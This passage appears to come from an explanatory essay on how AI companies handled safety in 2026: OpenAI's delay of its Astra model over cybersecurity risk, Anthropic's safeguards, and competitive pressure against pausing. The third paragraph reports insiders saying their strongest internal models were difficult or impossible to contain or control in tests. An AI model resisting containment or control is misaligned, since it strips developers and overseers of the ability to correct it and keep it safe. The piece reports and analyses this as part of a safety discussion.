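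Both companies responded by pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place.

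On 1 September, about three weeks after news of Astra's delay, OpenAI said that it would soon release the model broadly. It had concluded that Astra did reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and planned to limit the strongest abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few weeks can be enough to add a safeguard, but not to solve a research problem that has lasted for years. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) that month said that the field had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

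More than two dozen people told Mills that by late November many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are.

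OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. It also said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If that is right, delaying a release may do little to prevent a first critical try, which could happen while only the company's own staff are using the model. Delaying training helps more because it gives researchers extra time before the stronger system exists.

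Competition limits how long any company will wait. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's models in early 2026 after a dispute over safety, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. On a podcast quoted by Gardels, Russell said that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Such limits would address Christiano's worry about institutions more directly than one company's delay, because developers could take the time to learn from a failure without being overtaken by a competitor.
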